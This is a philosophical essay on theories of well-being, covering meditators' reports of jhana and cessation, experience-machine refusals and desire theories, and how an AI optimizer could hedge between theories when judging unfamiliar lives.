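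Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Jhanas* quotes a reader who complains that people who claim to reach jhana offer even less evidence than people who claim telekinesis, and win admiration without having to do anything difficult. The comparison with telekinesis is unfair, since a report of pleasure doesn't conflict with anything we know about the world, and we accept people's reports of headaches without a scan. But meditators do have an incentive to impress, which casts more doubt on claims that the bliss is many times better than sex than on the modest claim that meditation can feel very good.

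### Why people leave the bliss

Many people who report this bliss also say they spend little time in it. Chapin says he can reliably reach the fifth jhana. The jhanas were the core of his practice for two months. Then he tired of them, and now he returns to them once or twice a month. He prefers a calmer practice that is less obviously pleasurable, and he thinks most people who learn the jhanas have a similar history. Nick Cammarata, an AI researcher, has called them the "freest of free lunches", but according to Astral Codex Ten's *nick cammarata on jhana*, he often forgets they are an option.

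Nadia Asparouhova, who wrote the Asterisk article, had hardly meditated before she attended a Jhourney retreat, where she reached the first jhana in her first hour of practice. Within two days she found it saccharine, felt run down, and was slipping into it against her will. She enjoyed the bliss again the next day, but soon lost most of her interest in it.

Other practitioners are more drawn to the bliss. One man Brahinsky and colleagues interviewed said that he would rather stay in the state, and that he spent the rest of the day trying and failing to get back to it. Another interviewee found it hard to keep out of jhana on the last day of the retreat. So meditators often, but not always, report losing interest in bliss, and nobody has counted how many do.

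"Available at will" may also be an exaggeration. Jay Michaelson, who has taught jhana retreats, writes in *What is Meditation For?* that jhana takes days to reach and doesn't fit into a daily routine. If he is right about most people, they may neglect it for the same reason they neglect exercise. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asks how many minutes away a town of free feasts, wonderful sex and devoted friends would have to be before you went less than once a week. Most people can probably imagine a fairly short distance being enough to put them off. A hedonist can therefore say that people who rarely enter jhana are failing to do what would be best for them.

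Chapin concludes instead that people don't really want pure pleasure, because they also want security, purpose, novelty and the approval of others. He compares isolated pleasure to licking sugar cubes instead of eating apple pie. This fits his history well. But he also says that pure pleasure soon becomes boring or even annoying, and someone who is bored and annoyed is no longer feeling pure pleasure. Asparouhova's bliss likewise came with exhaustion. If the bliss itself faded or became unpleasant, a hedonist would expect them to leave it. To challenge hedonism, they would have to say that the bliss felt as good as ever and that leaving it was still better for them.

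A hedonist might also reply that calm is the greater pleasure. The Epicureans thought freedom from pain and disturbance was the height of pleasure, and people can enjoy a quiet evening more than a party. One of Chapin's readers mentions a teaching that each jhana feels better than the last because the meditator is holding on to less. However, Chapin finds the fourth jhana more restful than pleasurable, and traditional Buddhist texts describe it as neither painful nor pleasant. Hagerty and colleagues also rank it below the first three for joy. If these descriptions are right, someone who prefers the fourth jhana to the first is not choosing the greater pleasure.

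A hedonist could answer that a pleasure is any experience a person likes for its own sake, so a meditator who likes calm more by definition gets more pleasure from it. This fits some theories of pleasure. But if every preference between experiences shows which one is more pleasant, a meditator's preference between jhanas could not be evidence for or against hedonism.

Practitioners may have learned from Buddhist teaching what to prefer. Shaila Catherine co-wrote the paper by Brahinsky and colleagues and taught the retreat they studied. She asks students to look out for craving for spiritual bliss so that they can uproot it. According to Asterisk, many teachers in another Buddhist movement regarded the jhanas as a hedonistic distraction from liberation. A student who says after such teaching that she prefers equanimity may be reporting what she found or repeating what a good student is supposed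 to find. If she is repeating it, her preference fails Mill's condition that judges must not feel obliged to have it.

Doctrine can't easily explain every case. Asparouhova went to a secular retreat where the instructors wanted meditation to be fun, and her goal was to reach the first jhana and then stop. She lost interest in it anyway. But she had interviewed practitioners beforehand, and the instructors helped her decide which state she had been in. A better test would randomly assign beginners to two retreats that taught the same technique. Teachers would present bliss as the goal at one retreat and as a stage to leave behind at the other. If both groups came to prefer the calmer states, doctrine would be a much less likely explanation.

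The practice may also have changed what people want. Chapin says he could reach the jhanas only after getting over his self-hatred, and Cammarata says he is less interested in casual sex now that he has an easier source of pleasure. Brahinsky's interviewees spoke of letting go of their egos and expectations. These changes may well be improvements, but they make the resulting preferences hard to use as evidence. Someone who has practised wanting less for 20,000 hours will probably prefer calm whether or not calm is better for other people. Mill would ask whether she can still fully enjoy excitement. If she can't, she is no longer qualified to compare the two. But if we conclude that she can't from the fact that she prefers calm, we are disqualifying her because of her answer.

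Several of these explanations are probably true, for different people. All except Chapin's are compatible with hedonism, and a hedonist would expect some people to drift away from a pleasure that takes effort and fades with use. So their drifting away is only weak evidence that things other than pleasure are good for them.

Self-selection weakens the evidence further. According to a sceptical comment in *speedrunning on demand bliss for improved productivity*, a discussion of Jhourney's retreats, about 66 per cent of participants said they had experienced a jhana, and about 60 per cent of those said it was the best thing to happen to them in at least six months. People who pay $1,295 for bliss, the price given in the comment, are unlikely to be typical, and they have a reason to feel that the money was well spent. Even so, about four in ten of those who reported a jhana didn't call it the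 best thing in six months. They may have had a weak version of the state, or judged a new job or a new baby to be better for them than a few hours of bliss.

Memory is a problem even for sincere and experienced practitioners. Brahinsky and colleagues interviewed meditators in the weeks after the retreat and couldn't always tell whether people were describing the moments before a jhana, the jhana itself, or its aftermath. Catherine teaches that a meditator in deep absorption perceives little except the inner light she is concentrating on, and would notice changes in her joy only before or after. On this view, some of the most vivid descriptions of joy are of the moments just before or after absorption. Asking people during absorption doesn't solve the problem, because the question disturbs the state. Ganesan's meditator couldn't even signal when he moved between the last three jhanas.

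Even with these faults, the reports correct the common assumption that anyone who could produce intense bliss would become addicted to it, like the rat at its lever. Hagerty and colleagues say that meditators have reported no withdrawal symptoms when they stop, and that they need less effort over time to reach the same state. Cammarata has kept his job and his friends. Apparently a person can enjoy something enormously without craving more of it. So readers who reject a life of bliss because they picture a desperate addict may be rejecting addiction rather than bliss.

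### Cessation and the value of feeling nothing

Some meditators value a state that contains no pleasure. In *cessation*, they report, consciousness stops for a time. It may last only a moment. *Neurophenomenological Investigation of Mindfulness Meditation “Cessation” Experiences Using EEG Network Analysis* (van Lutterveld, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) examines such brief events using recordings of one adept's brain waves. *Extended* cessation may last for minutes or hours, and some Buddhist traditions have regarded it as the highest meditative attainment.

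*Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation* (2026), by Yang, Kadambi and colleagues, reports the first brain-imaging study of extended cessation. The participants were three men with at least 9,000, 15,000 and 35,000 hours of practice. Before each of three sessions, a participant resolved to stay in cessation for about 15 minutes. He pressed a button as he began to enter it and another when he came out. All three reported no experience in between. They said they typically felt vivid clarity and a strong, lasting peace afterwards, and many of their descriptions also mentioned deep joy.

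It is hard to establish that the meditators had no experience during cessation. A person who was conscious but formed no memories would give the same report, and the scans showed lower synchrony in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. They also showed higher synchrony in the visual cortex, which the researchers admit is surprising if all experience had stopped. In some other areas, one participant's results went in the opposite direction from the other two. The questionnaire asked about cessation as the men usually practise it, and two of them answered only after data collection had ended, so the answers aren't a direct record of what happened in the scanner.

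Meditators could also mean different things by "nothing". *Content-Free Awareness* describes an expert meditator who reported that, in the last minutes of a session in a noisy scanner, he was aware of no thought, sound, self, space or time. Yet he was sure he had been awake throughout, and he interpreted the state as a kind of consciousness known in Tibetan Buddhism. He felt deeply refreshed afterwards, as people do after cessation. A hedonist can call such a state pleasant if there was any feeling in it.

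If experience stops in cessation, hedonism implies that those 15 minutes are worth nothing in themselves, no better than dreamless sleep or a general anaesthetic and much worse than 15 minutes in the first jhana. Other mental state theories imply the same. It is therefore puzzling that people who can enjoy bliss would spend thousands of hours learning to feel nothing, and regard this as a greater achievement.

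The obvious reply is that cessation is valuable for what follows it. Suppose 15 minutes of bliss are worth 10 units a minute, for a total of 150. Cessation is worth nothing while it lasts, but if it makes the next five hours better by one unit a minute, it is worth 300. A hedonist trying to maximise pleasure should then choose cessation. The relief may be especially great for someone who usually worries a lot. Similarly, a patient may be grateful for an anaesthetic without thinking that unconsciousness is good in itself.

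This reply fits the reports well, because the three men mostly described how they felt after coming out. They couldn't have remembered the cessation as pleasant, since by their own account there was nothing to remember. Mill's test doesn't apply to cessation either, because the test compares pleasures and none occurred during cessation, though a meditator can still compare the afternoon that follows cessation with the afternoon that follows bliss.

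Some Buddhists would call the reply incomplete. On their view, all ordinary experience, including bliss, is unsatisfactory to some degree, so its complete absence is an improvement and not merely a means to one. A hedonist can accept this about experiences that are painful on balance, because zero is more than a negative number, but not about experiences that are pleasant on balance. Someone who judged cessation better in itself than the first jhana would therefore have to deny either hedonism or that the jhana feels good.

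Other theories can more easily explain how cessation could be good for someone. On a desire theory, it can be good for a person who wants it for its own sake. On an objective-list theory, it could be good if it taught her something true about her own mind, though the insight would come before or after the gap in consciousness. Both explanations need evidence that practitioners value cessation apart from the peace that follows. We could ask them whether they would still want it if it brought no peace and taught them nothing, and whether they would miss anything if a pill produced the same peace without the gap.

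## Refusing a strange life as evidence and as a preference that binds

If a meditator would want cessation even without the peace that follows, that desire alone may make cessation good for her on a desire theory. Similarly, someone who says "I won't plug in" to the experience machine may be expressing a desire for a real life, which on a desire theory can itself make the machine worse for her. Often she is also expressing a belief that life in the machine would be worse for her, and making a decision about her own life that other people have to respect whether or not it is a good one.

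Suppose a woman refuses only because she is attached to the life she has. Her belief that the machine would be worse is then poor evidence, since she would hold it whether or not it was true. But a simple desire theory still counts her desire to keep her life, because it doesn't discount desires that come from habit, such as the love people have for their home town because they grew up there. A conservative like Cohen would add that her attachment may be reasonable. Her decision is also still binding, unless her attachment keeps her from understanding what she is deciding.

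A factual mistake undermines a refusal more than attachment does. If someone refuses the machine because she expects power cuts, she wants to avoid waking up in a broken tank, and we learn nothing about whether she wants reality. She can also believe that a life would be better for her and still not want it, which may be true of people who refuse the machine themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it.

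### Wanting reality and wanting the machine

On a desire theory, the machine is bad for a woman who wants real friends and achievements, but good for her brother if he wants only the experiences. Discovering a bias does not change this as long as their desires stay the same.

In *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, Lowe and Stenberg base a further objection on this dependence on what people want. They ask whether someone who accepts a desire theory should want to *form* a desire to plug in. Suppose a woman's desires have a total strength of 100, with 60 units satisfied and 40 frustrated, for a balance of 20. A pill would replace them with equally strong desires for experiences that the machine reliably supplies, so plugging in would then raise her balance to 100. If the theory counts the desires she would have afterwards, it implies that she would be better off taking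 the pill and plugging in, despite her present desire for reality, which the pill would remove.

In *The Desire Machine*, Forrester (2024) makes a similar objection without a simulation. Forrester imagines minor brain surgery that makes a patient want everything that actually happens. The patient still lives in the real world and nothing frustrates her, but she loses any motivation to change things and becomes lethargic. Forrester thinks the surgery would clearly be bad for the patient, though a simple desire theory implies that it would be good.

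A desire theory has difficulty judging a change of desires. If it uses the desires a person has before the change, nearly every change looks like a mistake, because people are less likely to bring something about once they stop wanting it. Even a child's gradual loss of interest in becoming an astronaut looks like a mistake. If the theory uses the desires the person has after the change, it favours desires that are easy to satisfy, so taking up woodworking is a better ambition than going to Mars, and wanting things to be exactly as they are is best.

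Forrester proposes that a satisfied desire adds more to well-being the more *fitting* it is, meaning the more desirable its object is from that person's point of view. A woman who wants everything that happens wants every injustice, which is not a fitting thing to want. Welcoming injustice makes her morally worse but not obviously worse off, so her complete lack of projects is a better example. If, on Forrester's proposal, reality has to be worth wanting before it benefits us, then a desire for it is no longer enough to make the machine worse. We would also need to know whether the desire is fitting, and people's refusals would again be fallible evidence about that.

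### Lives that create their own approval

Some choices change the preferences we would use to judge them. In 2006 the philosopher Krister Bykvist discussed someone who knows that she will prefer to be single if she marries and to be married if she stays single. Many strange lives raise the opposite problem, because the person would approve of whichever life she ended up with.

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, gives a small example of this problem. He could go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he would not regret either choice. As with Heathwood's Brand-New Life, the verdict could then depend on which option he took, so Parfit also considers how strong his preferences would be. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed at home, staying at home gives him the better evening. Bykvist similarly holds that the better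 of two whole lives is the one the person would want more strongly while leading it.

Bykvist's principle is reasonable when neither option interferes with the person's standards. But a device that rewired her brain could make her approval as strong as its designer liked. If it made her want to stare at a wall more passionately than she would have wanted a good marriage, the principle would imply that a life spent staring at the wall was better than the marriage.

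Parfit's example of an addict shows how a theory might discount manufactured desires. You don't want to become an addict, but someone injects you anyway with a drug that gives no pleasure, and you have a lifelong supply. You always regret the addiction, but only mildly, because the only inconvenience is remembering to carry the drug. If we add desires up, your satisfied desires for the daily injections easily outweigh that regret.

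Parfit avoids this result by counting only *global* preferences, which are about a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. Before the injection you would prefer not to become an addict, and afterwards you would prefer to stop being one. He rejects the simpler solution of ignoring any desire that a person would rather not have. Someone in great pain wants it to stop and would rather not have that desire, so this solution would imply that the pain isn't bad for her.

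Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, finds a different problem with global preferences. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto herself to save five strangers prefers that outcome, but it surely isn't the one that is best for her. Heathwood would count only desires for things that genuinely attract a person, and ignore mere dispositions to choose something. Parfit's addict seems to take the drug without any enthusiasm, like the philosopher Warren Quinn's imaginary man who turns on every radio he sees. If the drug did appeal to the addict each morning and had no bad effects, Heathwood thinks it would benefit him, as a new hobby might, even if he wished he weren't addicted.

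This distinction makes a refusal less decisive. In another of Heathwood's examples, you let a friend have the last slice of pizza because you think it is the right thing to do, although you crave it all evening. You act as you chose to, but against your own interest. Someone might likewise refuse the experience machine because she believes people ought to live in the real world, even though she longs to plug in. On Heathwood's theory, her refusal would not make the machine worse for her. If a survey records only what people choose, we can't use it to distinguish her from someone who refuses because they love reality.

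Neither Parfit's solution nor Heathwood's works if the drug changes the addict's desires deeply enough. Suppose it also makes him look forward to each injection and feel glad, on the whole, to be an addict. Then his global preferences before and after the injection conflict, and the drug genuinely attracts him. Parfit's original case is easier to judge because the addict refuses the drug beforehand and regrets the addiction afterwards.

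Desire theorists can still appeal to desires that the stories leave out. Dale Dorsey imagines Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last tests and become one, or take a pill that makes her want, just as strongly, to be the pilot she already is. It seems she should take the tests, but on a simple desire theory both options are equally good for her. Yu (2022) replies in *Hidden Desires* that a real person in Faith's position would probably also want to keep the desires central to her identity and to avoid artificial changes to her psychology. The pill would frustrate both desires.

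Yu is probably right about Faith, and about most people who would refuse to let anyone rewire them. But a more powerful pill would remove these hidden desires too. On a theory that counts only the desires a person has at the time, the pill would frustrate those desires only for a moment, and decades of satisfied desires could easily outweigh that.

Dorsey's own solution is that Faith has no self-interested reason to take the pill, because changing what will be good for her is not a response to anything that is good for her now. Yu objects that people sometimes have reason to change their desires. A man who badly wants to be taller, for example, would be better off if he came to like his actual height. This is a convincing objection to a general rule against changing desires, but it doesn't show that rewiring benefits someone who refuses it, since the man would presumably be glad to lose his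 frustration.

### Whether a refusal would survive full information

Perhaps we should ask what people would refuse if they knew everything relevant. According to the philosopher Peter Railton, a person's good is what she would want herself to want if she were fully and vividly informed about herself and her circumstances, and reasoned without error. On this view, someone's refusal shows that the machine is bad for her only if a fully informed version of her would advise her to refuse.

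Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post by the writer Gwern, reconstructs his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The fully informed adviser has to know what each possible life would be like for the person living it.
2. Experience can teach things that no description can, so the adviser has to live these lives herself.
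3. If she remembers the earlier lives while living the later ones, she won't experience the later ones as the person would.
4. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she may judge the lives differently at different times, and we have no way to decide which judgement is correct.
5. Therefore she can't give a single authoritative verdict on all the lives.

Suppose one of the lives is that of a devout woman who has never seriously considered another way of living. An adviser who remembers forty years as a contented atheist can't know what her life is like from the inside. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel adds that the limitations an ideal adviser lacks help shape our ability to value anything.

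Gwern replies that advice can be useful without being infallible. A reader also suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps neither life is better. These are good replies for a choice between medicine and law, but they are less helpful with exotic lives. An adviser who has lived a wireheaded life may have been too absorbed in pleasure to form any judgement about it, and nobody can report on a life that never ends. An adviser would need an enhanced mind to understand an enhanced life from the inside, and she might then approve of it because she had acquired the desires that go with it. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, largely agrees with Sobel but makes more practical objections, such as the lifetimes it would take to learn enough.

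Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes our hope of a "birds-eye point of view" from which we could see all our possible lives at once. She questions whether a person with such a view would have any authority over us. One of Rosati's premises, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review of the paper, is that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. An adviser who has lived hundreds of lives may care about quite different things. Beaulieu responds, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, that a person's ideals about what kind of person to be are part of what motivates her. This helps if the woman who refuses the machine has an ideal of living in the real world and the adviser still shares it. If the adviser has given up the ideal, Rosati can ask why the woman should give it up too.

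David Enoch raises another objection to idealising desires. We have reason to keep a watch's battery charged because the watch is supposed to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, the reading would always be correct, and we would have no such reason to charge the battery. Likewise, if our desires make things good for us, it is unclear why we should correct them first. If we correct them because they can be wrong about what is good for us, we are treating them as evidence.

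A desire theorist can answer Enoch by requiring much less information. Someone who wants water and reaches for a glass of acid doesn't want what is in the glass. Telling her that it is acid corrects her belief but doesn't change her desire for water. We can correct a refusal of the machine in the same way, by making sure the person knows how the machine works and accepts that it does work. Murphy suggests that a theory with a more modest requirement of this kind might escape Sobel's and Rosati's objections. The students in Weijers's survey who showed imaginative resistance would need correcting even by this standard.

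### Why a mistaken refusal can still bind

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force her to do something. Courts often apply a similar principle to medical treatment. In a 1993 English case, a surgeon had given a 68-year-old man with schizophrenia and a gangrenous foot about a 15 per cent chance of surviving without an amputation. The man refused the operation, recovered with less drastic treatment, and asked the court to forbid the hospital to amputate in future without his written consent. The judge agreed because the man had understood and remembered what the doctors told him, believed it in his own way, and made a clear choice, which the judge did not have to find wise.

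By this standard, attachment to a familiar life wouldn't invalidate someone's refusal of the experience machine. It is a more serious problem if she can't believe that the machine works, because then she hasn't considered the offer she actually has. That would be a reason to show her a working machine and answer her questions, but it would hardly justify connecting her against her will.

Mill also argued that people usually know their own interests better than others do. This is a weak argument for respecting refusals of strange lives, since nobody who refuses one has ever lived it. But the people who want to override the refusal usually haven't lived it either. A better argument is that a refusal is easier to correct than an imposed life. A woman who refuses the machine this year can accept it next year. But if someone connects her and alters her desires so that she loves the machine, she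 will probably never ask to leave, even if connecting her was a terrible mistake.

If life in the machine would be far better for someone who refuses it, respecting her refusal may still deprive her of decades of that life, and she may die before she changes her mind. A utilitarian who was certain of the benefit might conclude that we should connect her. Anyone who thinks her refusal is binding has to accept that she is sometimes entitled to make herself much worse off. Our duty to respect her refusal is therefore no evidence about how well the other life would go.

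This authority also has limits. Parents can't defer to the decision of a child not yet conceived, because she hasn't made one. In 1980 Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future", which requires adults to preserve certain choices for them until they are old enough to make them. This right is a strong reason not to attach a baby to a device that would keep her too blissful to choose anything, but only a weak objection to giving her a slightly more cheerful temperament. It concerns who should decide how she lives, and it would apply even if the blissful life were the best one for her.

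Cases where a person has already been altered are harder. De Brigard's students imagined that they had been connected to the machine by mistake, and many chose to stay. The mistake doesn't take away their authority to decide what happens next. Likewise, a woman raised in a strict religious community is entitled to stay in it as an adult, even if her upbringing explains why she wants to. This authority depends on being able to understand and consider the alternatives. Someone too absorbed in bliss to follow the question has made no decision for us to respect, so others would have to judge what was best for them.

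### A refusal, an operation and gratitude

Suppose Marta, a violin restorer, learns of a brain implant that would make her permanently content. It would also remove her interest in violins and make her want the contentment more than anything. She understands that she would be delighted with the result, but she cares about her work and refuses. The company that makes the implant installs it while she is asleep. Ten years later, she spends most of each day sitting calmly by a window. She says the operation was the best thing that ever happened to her and thanks the company.

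Her gratitude doesn't show that her refusal was based on a mistake, because she had expected to be grateful. It also doesn't settle whether she is better off. According to hedonism, she is better off if her contentment amounts to more pleasure than her old life would have contained. A desire theory that counts the desires she has while living each life probably also implies that she is better off, but one that uses the desires she had when she refused implies that she is worse off. Counting only global preferences doesn't help, because she had one against the implant and now has one in favour of it. If the stronger preference counts, the company decided the result when it designed the device. On an objective-list theory, she has gained enjoyment and lost accomplishment, so the answer depends on how much each is worth.

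It is much clearer that the company wronged her, if refusals have any authority. Her gratitude doesn't change this, because the implant produced it. If gratitude of that kind could justify an operation, people could do anything to others as long as they also made them grateful. Gratitude would count for more if it came from the patient's own reflection, as when a child grows up and sees why her parents made her learn to swim.

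Someone can also be glad of his life without accepting that others were entitled to force it on him. In 1973 a gas explosion in Texas blinded Dax Cowart and burned about two-thirds of his body. His doctors kept treating him for months although he repeatedly demanded that they stop. He later became a lawyer and said that he enjoyed his life, but he still insisted that the doctors should have let him refuse treatment.

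Suppose a surgeon offers to remove Marta's implant. She listens, asks sensible questions and says no. He has some reason to remove it anyway, because she originally refused the implant knowing what it would do, and the company ignored her. But he would also be overriding the decision of someone who understands her situation. He might expect her to thank him once she was restoring violins again. She probably would, but the company could also predict that she would be grateful for the implant.

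## Which theory of well-being could guide an optimizer into unfamiliar lives

The company that gave Marta, the violin restorer, her implant altered only one life. An *optimizer*, meaning a powerful agent, such as an AI system, that pushes the world as far as it can toward whatever measure of good it was given, could alter everyone's, or create beings of a new kind. Its makers face a dilemma:

1. Verdicts on ordinary lives are better grounded than verdicts on exotic ones, but the theories of well-being mostly agree about ordinary lives.
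2. Verdicts on exotic lives separate the theories, but they are poorly grounded, partly because nobody has had feedback on such lives.
3. An optimizer looks for the lives that score highest on its measure, and these are likely to be exotic.
4. So its makers most need to know which theory is true in the cases where they have the least evidence.

Step 3 may seem surprising, because people who try to raise well-being today do ordinary things, such as curing diseases and paying for schools. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that the theories agree about how to help people today only because of how our world happens to be. A civilisation that could design new minds could produce pleasure, satisfied desires and knowledge separately. It could make blissful beings that know nothing, or beings that have everything they want but feel hardly any pleasure.

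Designers who train an AI system by reinforcement learning, which rewards the system for what it does, still have to decide which theory of well-being to use. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that the method covertly introduces "a brute form of hedonistic act utilitarianism". But the reward is only a number, which designers can attach to people's pleasure, their satisfied desires or their friendships.

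### The cost of a mistaken theory

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that acting on the wrong theory could lose almost everything of value. A future full of blissful "happiness machines" without autonomy or growth wastes nearly all of its potential if an objective-list theory is true. But if hedonism is true, a future of friendship, art and discovery may also be a tremendous waste, because the same resources could have supported happiness machines. No one would have to be unhappy in either future, so the inhabitants might never notice the mistake.

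The claim depends on how we measure the value of a future, which Moorhouse and MacAskill do using gambles. A future has less than half the value of the best achievable one if a fifty-fifty gamble between the best and human extinction would be better than having that future for certain. A future with a small fraction of the best one's value can therefore still be very good. One contributor to a *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* warns against picturing such futures as barren, since our own world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

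One reason to expect large losses is that the value of a future may be the product of several factors. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, each factor is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. Suppose a future scores 0.9 on four factors but only 0.05 on well-being, because its makers chose the wrong theory. The product is about 0.03, instead of the 0.59 it would be with 0.9 on all five. If we average the factors instead, the same mistake lowers the score only from 0.9 to 0.73.

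Moorhouse and MacAskill support the idea that factors multiply by describing people whose lives go well except that they have chronic pain or severe depression. These people may be much closer to the average level of well-being than to the best. This is modest support, because depression isn't a single bad factor among several good ones; it damages friendships, work and enjoyment all at once. Outsiders also tend to exaggerate how much one misfortune spoils a life, as the dialysis study found. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that bias is more likely to cloud our judgements about the future when experience and theory constrain them so little. This also applies to estimates of how much we would lose by following a wrong theory.

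In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, but they decline to favour any one account of flourishing. They add perfectionism, the view that a good life consists in exercising human capacities excellently, to the three usual kinds of theory. They think the four support one another, because virtues help people achieve meaningful goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness. They also warn that a system trained to maximise a single stand-in for well-being, such as happiness or productivity, may distort the well-being it was meant to serve.

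This advice is sensible for a system that helps people with their present lives, where virtue, achievement and happiness often do go together. In a wireheaded life, happiness no longer depends on virtue or achievement, so a system that could produce such lives would have to weigh the three against each other. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that when values fundamentally conflict, designing AI becomes "an inescapable exercise in normative choice rather than simple optimization".

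### Extending the theory that fits ordinary lives

We could look for the theory that best fits the lives we can judge and apply it to those we can't. Ordinary cases give us some evidence. Kagan's deceived businessman counts against hedonism, Ira's unwanted friendships count against a simple objective list, and Parfit's addict counts against measuring well-being by adding up satisfied desires. A theory on which people benefit from enjoying real goods, such as friendship and understanding, fits all three cases.

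Theories that agree closely about ordinary lives can disagree enormously about exotic ones. The table compares three simple formulas, using made-up ratings for the pleasure in a life and for its other goods.

| Life | Pleasure | Other goods | Pleasure only | Average of the two | Square root of their product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, well balanced | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ordinary, with fewer friends | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4.9 |
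| Much richer than ours | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Bliss and nothing else | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |

If we judge that having fewer friends makes the second life worse, we can reject the pleasure-only formula. To choose between the other two formulas, we would have to tell a life worth 5 from a life worth 4.9. Yet one of these formulas makes the blissful life 25 times as good as the rich one, and the other makes the blissful life worthless.

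More carefully chosen cases help a little. A hot bath seems to do a person some good even if she learns nothing and sees nobody while she is in it, which counts against the strict product. But such pleasures might add to well-being only up to some limit, and no ordinary life contains enough of them to show whether there is a limit or where it is.

Scientists often extend the simplest theory that fits their data, and hedonism is very simple. Newton's mechanics was also simple and fitted nearly everything people could measure at everyday speeds, but it is badly wrong about particles moving close to the speed of light. Physicists corrected it by measuring fast particles, but an optimizer could create a billion blissful beings and measure everything about their brains without learning whether pleasure alone had made their lives good. We should therefore have more confidence in theories that fit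 ordinary cases, but not enough to stake everyone's future on one of them.

### Hedging across theories

If we can't settle on one theory, we might give each theory influence in proportion to our *credence* in it, or how confident we are that it is true. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that how we should act when unsure which moral theory is true depends on how much information the theories provide. *Ordinal* theories only rank the options, while *cardinal* theories also tell us how much better one option is than another. Two cardinal theories are *comparable* if we can measure a difference on one against a difference on the other. When theories are comparable, we can multiply each theory's score for an option by our credence in the theory and add up the results.

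Suppose we have a credence of 0.2 in hedonism and 0.8 in its rivals, which for simplicity all give each life the same score. An optimizer can leave human lives as they are, make them much richer, or replace them with lives of pure bliss.

| Option | Hedonism's score | Rivals' score | Expected value | Expected value after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present lives | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.32 |
| Rich human lives | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.82 |
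| Bliss | 1,000 | −50 | 160 | 0.20 |

On the raw scores, bliss has an expected value of 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × (−50) = 160, compared with 100 for rich human lives. Bliss therefore ranks higher, even though we are 80 per cent confident that it is worse than leaving everything as it is.

The last column rescales each theory's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. Rich human lives are then worth (100 − 10) ÷ (1,000 − 10), or about 0.09, on hedonism and 1 on the rival theories. Their expected value is 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 1, or about 0.82, compared with 0.20 for bliss. With the raw scores, bliss wins whenever our credence in hedonism is above about 14 per cent, but after rescaling that threshold rises to about 52 per cent. So people who agree about how likely hedonism is can still disagree about whether to replace humanity with blissful beings, if they scale the theories differently.

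Neither way of scaling is obviously right. With raw scores, a theory can dominate just because its numbers are large. If hedonism gave bliss a score of a million, bliss would win even if our credence in hedonism were only about one in 6,700. Rescaling prevents this, but it makes the result depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose we add a world of constant torture, which hedonism scores at −1,000 and the rivals at −5,000. When we rescale again, bliss gets about 0.98 and rich lives about 0.91, so bliss now wins. It seems absurd that the possibility of a torture world should make bliss a better choice than rich human lives.

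Moorhouse and MacAskill object on similar grounds to scaling theories by their best and worst outcomes. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On theories that put no limit on value, the best possible future became correspondingly better. Under this scaling, the discovery would have cut those theories' influence on choices between familiar options to less than a billionth of what it was.

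Ordinary lives may not provide a common unit, because we can compare the theories' valuations of them in more than one way. In the example, hedonism and its rivals both value the change from present lives to rich ones at 90 points. If we treat these gains as equally important, we keep the raw scores and bliss has the higher expected value. But we could suppose that the theories agree about the value of the extra pleasure in rich lives, and that the rivals add an equal amount for friendship and understanding. The same change would then be worth twice as much on the rivals as on hedonism, so we should double the rivals' scores. Rich lives would then have an expected value of 180, compared with 120 for bliss.

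Verdicts about cases are evidence about how a theory should rank lives, and perhaps about how far apart it should place them. They aren't evidence about how a point on one theory's scale compares with a point on another's, so we can't use them to work out which supposition is correct. Even a perfectly reliable verdict on the blissful life wouldn't settle this, though it might make us so confident in one theory that we no longer needed to hedge.

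Moorhouse and MacAskill find the same sensitivity when they compare theories about the value of whole futures. They consider a cautious option with a 90 per cent chance of a very good but limited future, and a riskier one with a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a dystopia. One way of scaling the theories' scores strongly favours the cautious option. Another, which adjusts for how widely each theory's scores vary, favours it only narrowly. Comparing the theories in pairs favours the riskier option.

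We could avoid scaling by dividing resources according to credence, with a fifth going to bliss and the rest to rich human lives. This mixture scores 280 out of a possible 1,000 under hedonism and 70 out of 100 under the rival theories. It is a reasonable compromise between people who disagree, but a single person who is unsure which theory is true has less reason to adopt it, because on either scale in the table its expected value is lower than that of the best single option.

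### Small steps that people can undo

Hedonism and its rivals both rate rich human lives above present ones. An optimizer could therefore begin with changes that every serious theory supports, such as relieving chronic pain. It could then move gradually towards less familiar lives, in steps that people can undo, and ask those who have changed how their lives are going. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill recommends something similar for society. He would aim for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society could guide itself towards a near-best future, rather than for a narrow idea of the best possible one.

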